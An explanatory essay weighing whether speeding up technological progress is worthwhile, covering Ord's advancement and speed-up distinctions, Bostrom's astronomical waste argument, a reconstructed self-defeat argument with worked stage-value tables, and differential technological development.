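# Is It Worth Speeding Up Technological Progress if People Must Slow Down to Live in the Result?

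## What it means to speed up technological progress

Technological progress is the growth over time in what people know how to do. Its speed is partly a choice, since governments can fund more or less research and regulators can approve new products quickly or slowly. Ethicists and economists have long considered questions like whether people should try to speed up progress as a whole. Since about 2022, people have also argued publicly about this question in relation to artificial intelligence.

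People who want faster progress usually want something in particular from it. Suppose a woman of fifty hopes for a cure for ageing. At the present rate researchers will find one in forty years, probably too late for her, so she would like them to find it in twenty. She also looks forward to living in the world after the cure for, say, a century before another invention changes everything again. She does not want that century's worth of change compressed into fifty years. Whether she can have both depends on what "faster" means.

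### Stage, pace and trajectory

A *stage* is a state of technology and society that history passes through in order. The world before a cure for ageing is one stage and the world after it is another. *Pace* is the number of stages civilisation passes through per calendar year, so doubling the pace halves the years people spend at each stage. *Advancing progress* puts all of civilisation a fixed time ahead of where it would have been, after which it continues at the old pace. A *lasting speed-up* raises the pace and keeps it raised. A *trajectory change* has a lasting effect on where civilisation goes, whether or not it also changes the timing.

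Counting years from now, the woman's case looks like this:

| | Cure for ageing | Next great change | Years in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | year 40 | year 140 | 100 |
| Progress advances by 20 years | year 20 | year 120 | 100 |
| Lasting speed-up: the pace doubles | year 20 | year 70 | 50 |
| Trajectory change: everyone gets the cure, permanently, instead of only the rich | year 40 | year 140 | 100, in a different society |

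She gets the cure on the same date with the advance as with the lasting speed-up. The advance could come from twenty years at double pace followed by a return to normal. In that case, no one could tell the two apart during those twenty years, because they would differ only after the cure.

All this treats progress as one quantity. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) compares advancing progress to moving an "internal clock of civilisation" forward by a year, where the clock drives science, the economy, culture and moral norms. In practice, these would advance at different rates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a scenario in which AI compresses a century of progress into a much shorter period. It forecasts that mathematics and computational biology would speed up more than drug development, where experiments are slow and expensive. People waiting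 for a new medicine would therefore benefit less than the gains in those faster fields suggest.

### Two ways of classifying the changes

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy, divides the good an action can do into three kinds, according to how it affects the future. Curing a child's blindness has *proximate benefits*, which are short-run and fairly predictable, such as the child being able to see. It also slightly *speeds up development*, because the child grows up to do more work and the parents have more time for theirs. A few actions bring about *trajectory changes*. Beckstead describes the world's trajectory as a set of graphs of wealth, technology, happiness and so on over time. Speeding up development means the world reaches later points on these graphs sooner, whereas a trajectory change alters their shape.

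Whether an action speeds up progress or changes its trajectory depends largely on whether the result would have happened anyway. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else would have done so later, so his work mostly made electric light arrive sooner. The men who wrote the United States Constitution could easily have written a different document, and the one they wrote still shapes government policy and is hard to amend. Beckstead therefore counts it as a possible trajectory change.

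Beckstead counts preventing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, as an extreme case of a trajectory change. The forum post *Past and future trajectory changes* uses the term only for other kinds of lasting improvement. Beckstead's wider sense is more useful for a question about pace because it separates everything that changes where humanity ends up from everything that changes when it gets there.

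"Speeding up development" still runs together the advance and the lasting speed-up that the woman of fifty has such good reason to distinguish. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, separates them with a graph. Time runs along the bottom. The height of the curve, v(t), is the value of human life as a whole at time t; on a simple utilitarian reckoning, that is all the happiness at that moment minus all the suffering. The area under the curve, from now until humanity's end, is the total value of the future. Ord then considers four clean ways of altering the curve, each with an opposite:

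| Change | Effect on the curve | New curve | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement | moves it earlier by d years | v(t + d) | Delay |
| Speed-up | squeezes it in time by a factor g | v(g × t) | Slow-down |
| Gain | lifts it by a fixed amount a | v(t) + a | Loss |
| Enhancement | multiplies its height by a factor k | k × v(t) | Diminution |

In Ord's example of a speed-up, people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. In this case g is 1.01 and the lead keeps growing, whereas an advancement gives a constant lead. Saving a species that would otherwise have vanished might be a gain. An enhancement might come from improving humanity's values shortly before they become permanently fixed. Gains and enhancements are both trajectory changes in Beckstead's sense, and their worth is easy to calculate. Over a future of T years, a gain adds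 a × T, and an enhancement of 1% adds 1% to the whole. The worth of advancements and speed-ups depends on whether reaching each stage earlier also brings humanity's end forward.

In the *Summary thread essays on longtermism chapters*, an online discussion of the book that contains the chapter, Ord says that people who talk about speed-ups often conflate them with advancements and mainly mean advancements. They may be right to focus on advancements, because lasting speed-ups look rare. Farming greatly sped up history, but people took it up independently in at least five parts of the world. If one group hadn't, another would have, so an earlier start probably only moved the date. Ord leaves open whether the industrial revolution was a lasting speed-up, since scholars disagree about whether it would have happened without the start it had. The phonetic alphabet is a better candidate for a lasting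 speed-up because it arose only once. Advancing everything by a full year might take an effort comparable to a year's work by everyone alive, and Ord expects even a very well-placed project to advance things by only days.

The graph leaves out the fifty-year-old woman's wish to see the world after the cure in person. It adds up the value at each moment, and on the simple utilitarian view it doesn't matter who is there to enjoy it. Her wish has no special weight unless one's theory of value includes a reason to give it some.

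### The case for haste and its reversal

The best-known argument for urgency appears in *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), though the paper ends up rejecting it. The argument is that stars are burning unused energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support worthwhile lives, so with each moment of delay in settling space, some lives that could have existed never will.

Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies to which ours belongs, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If the energy of each star can run 10⁴² computer operations per second, and simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second, then a century of delay loses some 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ every second. A lower estimate, which doesn't assume that a computer could house a person, puts ten billion biological humans around an average star and still gives a loss of more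 than ten trillion potential lives per second.

On these figures, a technology policy that brought space settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity. In Ord's terms, this is a temporary advancement, because humanity reaches its full size a little sooner but the stars still burn out at the same time. The argument works on any view that adds up the good in different lives without counting later lives for much less, so it doesn't require strict utilitarianism. Bostrom thinks it would hold even with a moderate discount on the future.

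However, galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can realistically cause or prevent last years or decades. Never settling space would lose all of those billions of years. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth, in expectation, a delay of over ten million years. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible should therefore put safety far ahead of speed. On the lowest estimate, each second of delay still loses ten trillion lives, but extinction would lose far more.

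Beckstead and Ord also rank reducing extinction risk above speeding up progress, but they argue for it differently. Beckstead assumes a 1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years and, if it does, a 1% chance that it lasts 100 trillion, which gives an expected future of at least ten billion years. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million then adds 10,000 expected years, while speeding up development gains a few decades at best. Ord assumes that humanity lasts a million years, like a typical species, and that faster progress doesn't change when it ends. Advancing progress by one year is then worth about as much as raising the chance of surviving the near term by one in a million, and Ord thinks the second is much easier to achieve.

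Beckstead acknowledges that the probabilities are guesses, but the ranking holds even if they are far off. The ranking is more vulnerable to ethical objections, because nearly all the lives counted belong to people who do not exist yet. Beckstead also allows that faster development may raise or lower existential risk, which could easily outweigh the years gained.

### Whose lives count

On an *impersonal view*, the good in possible future lives counts, whoever lives them. If humanity dies out, most of the loss is the people who will never live. On a *person-affecting view*, outcomes matter for how they affect people who exist anyway, usually those alive now. Nobody suffers from never having been born, so extinction is bad because of what it does to the people it kills.

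The person-affecting view ends up considering only people who are already alive, because almost any large policy changes who will be born. Such a policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so different sperm fertilise different eggs. Two policies for the next fifty years would therefore produce two largely separate sets of people. Bostrom points out that typically no future person would then be better or worse off under one policy than under the other.

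These views have different implications for delay. Bostrom first supposes that nobody now alive will see space settled. In that case, extinction would mean that the six billion people alive in 2003 lost an average of about forty years of life each. For a person-affecting utilitarian, this would be a huge disaster, but one comparable in scale to world poverty and disease, so existential risk would not override every other concern.

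The balance between speed and safety shifts if a cure for ageing might let some people alive today survive into the new era. Bostrom thinks it overconfident to put the chance of that below 1%. A 1% chance of perhaps billions of years of excellent life is worth a great deal to the person who has it. That person has a stake both in humanity's survival and in living long enough to benefit from it. Someone with an impersonal view should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed, but someone with a person-affecting view has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. Bostrom (2026) makes this comparison in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all mental work.

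Beckstead argues at length against person-affecting views. In one of his cases, the choice is between a future of ten billion people with excellent lives and a future of many more people whose lives are barely worth living. Nobody in either future exists yet, or will exist regardless of the choice. On a strict person-affecting view, neither future is better, which is hard to believe. The impersonal view also has an implausible implication. In its simplest form, which adds up total wellbeing, the crowded future is better if enough people live in it. Many people hold some mixture of the two views, and Bostrom grants that a mixture could support either side.

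### Who wants speed and who wants delay

The loudest advocates of speed belong to a movement called *effective accelerationism*, or e/acc. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, the movement was announced on Twitter in May 2022 by an account named Beff Jezos, whose owner turned out to be Guillaume Verdon. Its followers believe that an industry ruled by fear will never produce much of benefit, and that people learn what a technology does by building it. The founders insist that they support work on aligning AI with human welfare.

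Progress advocates are less combative. In 2019 the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, called for a science of progress. Their reason was that technological, economic and cultural advances have transformed living standards over the past two centuries. The movement that grew around the idea tries to remove institutional obstacles to projects such as clean energy and new housing.

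Some AI enthusiasts go further and claim that a superintelligence could solve all of humanity's problems, and that we therefore have a moral duty to build one as fast as possible. Maréchal (2026) describes this belief in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* and attacks it as speculative hype.

Calls to slow down come mostly from parts of the AI safety movement and usually concern advanced AI, not technology in general. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) recounts that in October 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable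 and the public strongly supports it. In the institute's polling, 64% of Americans wanted superintelligence to be proven safe and controllable before anyone builds it.

A recurring argument on this side is that technological power grows faster than human wisdom and oversight, so dangerous tools reach people who cannot use them safely. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments people give about AI risk, attributes versions of it to ten speakers. One can share this worry without wanting a slowdown. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that human decision-making would struggle to keep up with very fast progress, but says explicitly that it does not conclude fast progress would be worse than progress at the usual pace.

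People can also want to slow down for personal reasons. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and fears that an AI catastrophe could come before age 65, a stake as personal as that of the woman waiting for her cure.

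## The argument that speeding up defeats its own purpose

A lasting speed-up would bring the woman of fifty her cure sooner but halve the time she could spend in the world after it. Her difficulty is one case of a more general argument, which writers on progress usually give only in pieces. The version below is a reconstruction:

1. The point of speeding up progress is to live in the better world it will bring.
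2. A faster pace shortens the time people spend at every stage, including the one they want.
3. Whatever makes the wanted stage arrive sooner also makes the stages after it arrive sooner.

So a general speed-up does not by itself give people more of the world they want. Anyone who wants to live in that world also needs a way to slow down once they reach it.

Ord comes close to this when discussing lasting speed-ups that also bring forward humanity's end. People would then pass through all the same levels of value but spend less time at each. A footnote in the online essay *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* comes close to the conclusion, suggesting that humanity might ideally stop just short of the technology that would kill it and stay there. The reconstruction adds premise 1, which turns a fact about timing into an objection to what many advocates of speed want.

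### How far the premises hold

The argument doesn't apply to people whose motives for speed differ from the one in Premise 1. Some enjoy inventing things, and some are impatient and would rather have a good thing soon than more of it later.

Premise 2 follows from the definition of pace, but it assumes that the people living through the stages don't speed up too. Sandberg (2018) points out that if everything sped up equally, nothing would change, because we mostly notice time when things change relative to each other. If human minds ran on computers at double speed, five calendar years might hold as much experience as ten do now. For people with bodies, though, a childhood or a forty-year friendship still takes as long as it did in 1800.

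Premise 2 also applies only while the faster pace lasts. If the pace slows to normal when the cure arrives, as the conclusion calls for, the woman keeps her full century.

Premise 3 is the most open to dispute, because it would be false if a society could accept the cure and refuse whatever research brought next.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is about how long a stage lasts, and a particular person may care more about whether she lives to see it. Without a speed-up, the woman may well die before the cure arrives. If the pace doubles for good, she could live for fifty years after it arrives. That is half as long as the stage would otherwise have lasted, but without the speed-up she might have had none of it. The argument is therefore much stronger for the young and people not yet born than for anyone who would otherwise miss the better world.

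### The arithmetic of lived value

Suppose history passes through a series of stages, and give each one a quality q, meaning the amount of good that a year at that stage contains. If the pace at a stage is p stages per year, the stage lasts 1/p years and contributes q/p. The *lived value* of history is the sum over all its stages:

lived value = q₁/p₁ + q₂/p₂ + … + qₙ/pₙ

As long as the qualities are positive, a faster pace reduces what each stage it applies to adds to the total. It can raise the total only if people reach stages they would otherwise have missed, or get more years at the last stage.

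Take ten stages with qualities 1 to 10, each lasting ten years. The qualities add up to 55, so the lived value is 550. What happens at other paces depends on how history ends:

| How history ends | Half pace | Normal pace | Double pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| On completing stage ten | 1,100 | 550 | 275 |
| In year 100, with quality rising by 1 per stage until then | 300 | 550 | 1,050 |
| In year 100, with progress stopping at stage ten | 300 | 550 | 775 |

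If history ends when people complete stage ten, doubling the pace halves the total, because people go through the same stages in half the time. If history ends in year 100 regardless of pace, doubling the pace takes people through twenty stages instead of ten, and the total nearly doubles. If history ends in year 100 but progress stops at stage ten, people finish that stage in year 50 and have another fifty years there, each worth 10.

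The middle row shows that premise 1 can mean two things. At double pace, someone who wants the particular world of stage ten gets five years of it instead of ten, while someone who wants a world *at least as good* as stage ten gets 55 years, because each of the next ten stages is better. The self-defeat argument is therefore strongest against people attached to a particular way of life. It is weaker against people who just want life to improve, provided that life keeps improving and nothing ends it early.

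People need not keep the same pace throughout. They could go through stages one to nine at double pace, reach stage ten in year 45 and stay there until year 100. Their total would be 775, the same as if progress had stopped by itself. If completing stage ten would have killed them, staying there raises their total from 275 to 775.

Even so, hurrying through a tolerable stage helps only if something limits people's time regardless of how fast they progress, as the life of the Sun does. If nothing could end history except completing stage ten, people could take as long as they liked over stage one, and every extra year there would add 1 to the total. For the woman of fifty, ageing is such a limit until somebody finds the cure.

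Hurrying through a bad stage is a gain even if history ends when stage ten is complete rather than at a fixed date. If every quality in the example is 4 lower, the stages run from −3 to 6, and the total at the normal pace is 150. Doubling the pace only during the three negative stages halves their 60 units of harm and raises the total to 180. Doubling it throughout cuts the total to 75, because the good stages are also shortened.

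Some people think we are living through a negative stage now. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* allows that technology may have done great net harm so far if the suffering of animals in factory farms counts. If future technology or moral change would end factory farming, that would be a reason to reach that point quickly. But advocates of progress may not welcome this defence, because it assumes that progress has so far produced a world worse than nothing.

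### What a one-year advance is worth

The ten-stage example is about lasting changes of pace. Ord also works out the value of advancing progress by one year. Divide the area under Ord's curve, which is the total value of the future, into three pieces:

- A is the value of the coming year.
- B is the value of everything after that, up to the date when humanity would end if nobody intervened.
- C is the value that one more year would have had if humanity had survived past that date.

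If nobody intervenes, the future is worth A + B. If people advance progress by a year, they skip A and go straight to B. What happens after B depends on why humanity ends.

An *exogenous* end time is a calendar date that does not depend on how far progress has gone. In that case people reach the end of B with a year to spare, so they also get C, and the future is worth B + C. The gain is C − A. Because a single year is short, C is roughly one year at the final quality of life and A is one year at the present quality:

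gain from a one-year advance ≈ final-year quality − present quality

An *endogenous* end time arrives when humanity reaches a certain stage, for example when somebody invents a weapon that soon kills everyone. Progress brings that invention forward by a year too, so nobody ever gets C. The future is worth B alone, and the change is a loss of A:

loss from a one-year advance ≈ present quality

These approximations are accurate to within about 5% if the value of human life changes by less than 5% a year. In the ten-stage example, where stage ten lasts until the end of history, the advance raises the total from 550 to 559 if that end is exogenous and lowers it to 549 if it is endogenous.

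An advance can do harm even when it makes life at least as good on almost every date. In the example, the improvements up to the end add up to 9, but humanity ends a year sooner, and the lost year was worth 10. Ord's essay *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, which Forethought published, compares this to skipping a good early song on an album that keeps getting better. You reach the best songs sooner, but you hear one song fewer.

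Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, philosophers who defend giving great weight to the long-term future, get the same result for an exogenous end by dividing history into equal periods. Advancing progress by one period replaces the first period with an extra one in the final state. The benefit is the length of a period times the difference in value per year between the two. It could be small or enormous, depending on how far above its present quality life eventually levels off.

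#### Which kind of end to expect

Humanity's end would be exogenous if it came from the Sun burning out, a supervolcano or an asteroid. The Forethought essay counts nuclear war, running out of resources and the slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence as endogenous. Ord claims that people who favour general progress have left a gap in their case. Historians can show that progress has made lives longer, freer and more prosperous, but their evidence can't show whether it will also bring the end forward. Ord does not say which kind of end is more likely, and he denies arguing that advancing progress is bad.

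Ord thinks that economists have missed the gap partly because their models often let progress continue forever. If the curve never ends, shifting it a year earlier always adds another year on the right to make up for the one skipped. The essay likens this to a Ponzi scheme, in which each round of investors is paid with money from the next.

Many economic models also give less weight to value just because it comes later. With enough discounting, a one-year advance can look good even if it leaves humanity with less value overall. But the argument for progress then depends on impatience, at the expense of whoever is alive near the end. Ord rejects such discounting, as most moral philosophers do, because it treats people unequally according to when they live.

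#### A lasting speed-up raises the stakes

An advance is worth the same whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion, unless a longer future also reaches greater heights. A lasting speed-up matters more the longer humanity lasts. If the pace rises by a factor g and humanity would otherwise have lasted T years, Ord's formulas are:

| | Exogenous end | Endogenous end |
|---|---|---|
| One-year advance | final quality − present quality | − present quality |
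| Lasting speed-up | (final quality − average quality) × (1 − 1/g) × T | − average quality × (1 − 1/g) × T |

In the ten-stage example, the average quality is 5.5, the final quality is 10, T is 100 and g is 2. The formulas give a gain of 225 or a loss of 275, consistent with the totals of 775 and 275 above.

If humanity would otherwise last a million years and its end is endogenous, so that faster progress brings it sooner, a lasting speed-up of 1% loses about 9,900 years of average quality. A one-year advance loses only one year of present quality. Most inventions probably change only when things happen, so faster research usually has an effect closer to that of an advance. The self-defeat argument is therefore a serious objection to raising the pace permanently, but a minor one to getting a particular result a few years early.

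Ord also considers a *temporary* advancement, in which civilisation moves ahead of its original schedule and later returns to it. This does the most good if the lead ends when life is at its best. In the ten-stage example, people would skip a year at stage one and spend an extra year at stage ten, for a gain of 9. Because the timing of the end doesn't change, it doesn't matter which kind of end it is.

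The woman of fifty would benefit greatly from a change like this. If researchers found the cure in year 20 but the next great change still came in year 140, she would have up to 120 years in between. These numbers illustrate the self-defeat argument's conclusion that people should hurry to the best stage and then spend the time they saved there.

### What if progress levels off?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013), in *How useful is “Progress”?*, had already questioned the value of speed on different grounds. He argued that faster progress gets us to the same destination sooner, which does little for the world unless we are in a rush. This argument doesn't depend on humanity bringing about its own end.

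A fuller version from 2014 starts with the question of why progress has done so much good. Better technology improves life now and helps people invent more technology. That explains why progress and welfare have risen together, but it gives us no reason to expect this to continue for ever. Growth must eventually run into physical limits. The forum post *Will the vast majority of technological progress happen in* quotes MacAskill's calculation that if the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy.

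After progress levels off, people will live at about the same level whether they got there early or late. If the world of 1900 had appeared in 1800, the nineteenth century would have been much better to live in, but everything after that would have happened the same way, a hundred years sooner. People who care about the next few generations would see that better century as a very large benefit, but for those who give equal weight to everyone who will ever live, it is small compared with anything that changes the final level.

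Christiano's early readers found the argument hard to follow. In *Link blog on effective altruism*, a LessWrong discussion of these posts, one reader thought it assumed that progress was worth nothing and then concluded the same. Another asked what decision could depend on comparing today's world with tomorrow's, since nobody can choose between them. Christiano replied that the comparison helps us judge real choices, such as how much it is worth to speed up science. We can split any action's effect into a part that moves the world along its existing path and a part that pushes it off that path. The second part will usually matter far more in the long run.

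AI Impacts has published a related argument that taking care in developing AI could be worth more than moving at full speed, even with no risk of extinction, because the systems people build now will shape later ones. Starting with emulations of human brains might lead to a quite different outcome from starting with language models. If so, people who take the first available approach for the sake of speed may be choosing an outcome without having compared it with the others.

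Ord replies to the levelling-off argument that the height of the final level matters. If humanity has spread to billions of worlds by then, one more year at that level could be worth vastly more than a year now, and people get that extra year by arriving a year earlier. The benefit doesn't grow with the length of the future, so reducing the risk of extinction can easily be worth more. That makes speed less important than safety, but to show that speed does harm, one must also show that it brings humanity's end sooner.

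The ten-stage example suggests that they are both right. Suppose progress stops at stage ten. Doubling the pace then gains 225 units, whenever history ends:

| History ends in | Lived value, normal pace | Lived value, double pace | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 100 | 550 | 775 | 225 (41%) |
| Year 10,000 | 99,550 | 99,775 | 225 (0.2%) |

The gain never disappears, as Ord says, but it becomes a tiny share of the whole, as Christiano's argument implies. The self-defeat argument also fails if nothing comes after the wanted stage, because speeding up can't cut that stage short, and people at double pace reach it 45 years earlier. But this defends speeding up only for someone who believes that the world they want is the last stage. A cure for ageing is unlikely to be the last important invention, so someone who looks forward to the world just after it can still lose much of that world to whatever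 comes next.

### Should we bet on the better ending?

If we don't know whether humanity's end will be exogenous or endogenous, we can weigh the two possibilities. Suppose the final year would be ten times as good as the present one. Counting the present year's value as 1, a one-year advance gains 9 if the end is exogenous and loses 1 if it is endogenous, so it breaks even when the chance of an exogenous end is one in ten. In general, the break-even chance is the present quality of life divided by the final quality. If the final year would be a million times as good as this one, the advance breaks even at a one-in-a-million chance of an exogenous end.

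*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* makes a similar bet. It argues that if humanity ends through its own technology, it will have ended early, and probably while still confined to Earth, with power in few hands and poor judgement about risk. Humanity is likely to have achieved much more if only something outside its control could end it. So even if the two kinds of future are equally likely, we should act as though we are in the more valuable kind and speed up.

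This is only partly convincing. If humanity spreads across the galaxy, the final year may well be far better than the present one, which does favour an advance. But a longer future doesn't by itself make an advance worth more, since the length of the future does not appear in Ord's formula for the value of an advance. The essay therefore overstates the case by comparing the total value of the two futures. It also concedes that endogenous ends could be so much more likely that slowing down is the better bet. In its example, futures with an endogenous end are 15 times as likely and futures with an exogenous end are 10 times as valuable. If that tenfold difference were between the final year and the present one, Ord's formula would also favour slowing down, because the break-even odds would be nine to one.

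According to the essay, speeding up may also make an endogenous end more likely, because people who act in haste tend to reflect less and make more mistakes.

The bet also does little to support premise 1. When it succeeds, most of the benefit is an extra year at the end of history, perhaps millions of years from now. Someone with an impersonal view may gladly accept that, but it gives no more time to the people who wanted to enjoy the world just after the cure for ageing.

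### Other objections to Ord

Some people doubt that a one-year lead could last for thousands or millions of years, because the effects of most good deeds fade, and it would be strange if a burst of research today made the last year of history disappear. Ord answers that the state of the world in the year 3000 will depend mainly on how far science, the economy, culture and morals have come by then. If all of them are a year ahead, nothing about the date itself will make them lose that lead. A lead in only one field may not last, because the other fields may hold it back.

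The result also doesn't require history to follow a fixed course. Suppose that progress is partly random and that the chance of extinction each year depends only on the stage humanity has reached. The expected value of the future from today is then the value people can expect before they reach some later stage, plus the value they can expect from that stage on. Jumping straight to that stage removes the value in between and adds nothing if humanity is certain to get there anyway. But if humanity might go extinct on the way, the jump also avoids that danger and could be worth making. Ord accepts that an advance that skips a year of risk as well as a year of life can be good even when all later risks come sooner. Whether it is good overall depends on how dangerous the skipped year is compared with how much it is worth.

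Others reply that progress is better than stagnation. Ord agrees that this may be true and that the argument doesn't refute it. If progress is fragile, people may need to protect it even if it eventually brings about humanity's end. But showing that progress shouldn't stop doesn't show that it should go faster, or that governments should spend more on research than they already do.

The most practical objection is that any research grant or law advances some kinds of progress more than others, and these differences could easily matter more than a small change in when progress as a whole arrives. Ord accepts this too and would welcome a case for advancing particular kinds, though that would no longer be a case for progress in general. If advancing everything together is bad and advancing some parts is good, then advancing the remaining parts is probably even worse. Nuclear weapons, climate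 change and the large-scale depletion of resources became possible only through scientific, technological and economic progress. The case for speed might therefore become a case for faster moral and institutional progress, with some delay to science, technology and economic growth. Many advocates of progress will dislike this, since those are the areas most of them wanted to speed up.

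## Whether people can choose some results of progress and refuse others

The self-defeat argument depends on premise 3, that whatever brings the wanted stage sooner also brings the later stages sooner. Society might escape the argument by speeding up some technologies and holding back others. If that fails, the woman of fifty might escape it on her own by taking what she likes from a fast-moving society and ignoring the rest.

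### Why results come together

Some inventions have so many uses that nobody can have only the welcome ones. Economists call them *general-purpose technologies*, and electricity and computers are the usual examples. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* describes a more extreme one that nobody has built, an assembler that would make a wide range of objects atom by atom from a design file. An assembler that could make surgical tools could presumably also make self-copying robots that destroy the biosphere, if someone gave it a different file. A government could restrict how people used the machine, but inventing it would make both uses possible at once.

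Technologies with unrelated uses can depend on the same inputs. Faster computer chips help biologists look for a cure for ageing and help people build advanced AI. Brian Tomasik, following Bostrom, warns in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013) that better hardware would bring general AI sooner and let more groups join the race to build it. It could also make AI's arrival more abrupt, because the computing power would already exist when somebody found the missing software idea. Education is also a shared input, since it makes a society wiser and trains its engineers.

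Each stage also makes the next one possible. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) describe technology as a tree of dependencies, in which nobody can invent the telescope before somebody has learned to grind lenses. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and they argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides.

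### How fixed is the order?

Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in two places at once. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. Isolated societies also converge. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, tax officials and a professional army in a civilisation that had developed separately from his own for over 10,000 years.

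This is good evidence that individual inventors seldom matter much, but weaker evidence about when inventions appear. By 1519 smiths in Europe and Asia had worked iron for more than two thousand years, while the Aztecs did not smelt it at all. Societies developing along the same general path can evidently be very far apart in some technologies.

The woman of fifty never asked for the next great change to be cancelled, only for it to come late enough that she could enjoy the world before it. Barnett and colleagues, the most determinist writers in the debate, deny that people can forgo a technology forever but accept that they can delay it. They therefore concede the point on which premise 3 depends, at least for some technologies.

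They also offer a useful guide to which technologies people can refuse. The United States could nearly give up nuclear power, they argue, because coal, oil and gas do the same job at a similar price. Nobody has gone ahead with human cloning because it would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. Restraint fails when a technology quickly gives its adopters an overwhelming advantage that nothing else can match. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The American government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and had to give up within five years.

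Critics think even this leaves people too little room. The entrepreneur Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that people can develop some technologies ahead of others, and the title compares the Mechanize view to a belief in predestination. Jan Kulveit objects that the argument ignores agency. Humanity is badly coordinated, but Kulveit sees a trend towards more deliberate collective action, and a civilisation that acted deliberately could choose which branches of the tree to develop. Kulveit may be right, but the prediction depends on institutions that mostly don't exist yet, and policymakers now have to work with the kind of leaky bans used over the last two centuries.

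### Changing the order instead of the speed

In 2002, Bostrom accepted much of the determinist case but still thought that people had an important choice, because they can influence how fast each technology develops and perhaps which comes first. They probably can't prevent a technology with large commercial potential, since the world contains many independent powers and nobody can watch them all. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single violation of a ban on self-copying robots could be fatal.

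Bostrom therefore proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. In biology, this would involve working more on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons as long as possible. Defences against hostile assemblers should be in place before many countries have assemblers, since a technology is very hard to contain once many people have it.

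The order in which technologies arrive can matter even when all of them are dangerous. Bostrom argued that superintelligence would help people build defences against assemblers, while assemblers would do little to make superintelligence safer. Since people would eventually have to face both dangers, he concluded that it was better to face superintelligence first. His conclusion depends on guesses about two machines that did not exist, but people can apply the same reasoning to other pairs of technologies by asking which one would help them manage the dangers of the other.

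Tomasik applies the idea to knowledge in general and wants moral and political wisdom to develop ahead of technical power. If people in the Middle Ages had rushed to the point where they could almost build general AI, their institutions would have improved along the way, but they would have missed centuries of political and philosophical learning and made worse decisions about AI. Tomasik adds that reflection helps only if it is widespread, because if careful people stop to think while everyone else keeps going, careless people will make the decisions.

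Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has promoted a version called *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, which favours technologies that help people defend themselves without handing control to a central power. He is hopeful because earlier technology caused smog, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer, and later technology helped to solve them. People had years to respond to those problems, but critics doubt that a hostile superintelligence would allow them as much time. Critics also suspect that AI may favour attack in some areas. A system trained to manipulate people has a clear target to optimise, but it is much harder to specify what a system that protects people from manipulation should do.

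How far people can choose some results of progress and refuse others depends on how unevenly real projects affect different technologies. Tomasik is unsure whether economic growth as a whole is good for the long run, because it encourages trade and democracy but also speeds up weapons development. Particular projects are usually more clearly good or bad. For example, a vaccine factory and a weapons laboratory both count as biotechnology, but funders can give more to one than the other.

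#### The seat belt

In *Do you think fast progress is dangerous?*, a discussion on a forum for progress advocates, the opening post argues that fast progress is safe because inventing the seat belt ten years earlier would have saved thousands of lives. A reply objects that not all inventions are like seat belts. It notes that people drove for decades before belts became common, and argues that to avoid repeating that delay, people should "steer" and "sequence" progress, for instance by building safety measures into the first version of a new technology.

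Some invented numbers make the disagreement clearer. Suppose people would normally drive for fifty years before anyone invented the seat belt:

| | Years of driving without belts |
|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | 50 |
| All progress advances by ten years | 50 |
| The pace doubles | 25 |
| The belt alone comes ten years earlier | 40 |

Bringing every technology forward by the same amount saves nobody, because cars arrive earlier along with seat belts. Doubling the pace of progress does shorten the dangerous period between the two, and in this example it does so even more than introducing only the seat belt earlier, so the opening post is partly right. But doubling the pace also halves the time people spend at every good stage that follows, which an earlier seat belt does not. The post's example therefore supports speeding up one protective technology rather than all technology, and the two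 sides end up agreeing that faster safety work would have been best.

The post also argues that no technology can get far ahead of the rest, because innovation in one field spills over into others. The Romans, for example, could not have built an atomic bomb. But even a short lead can do harm. Cars were only a few decades ahead of their safety equipment, and a great many people died as a result.

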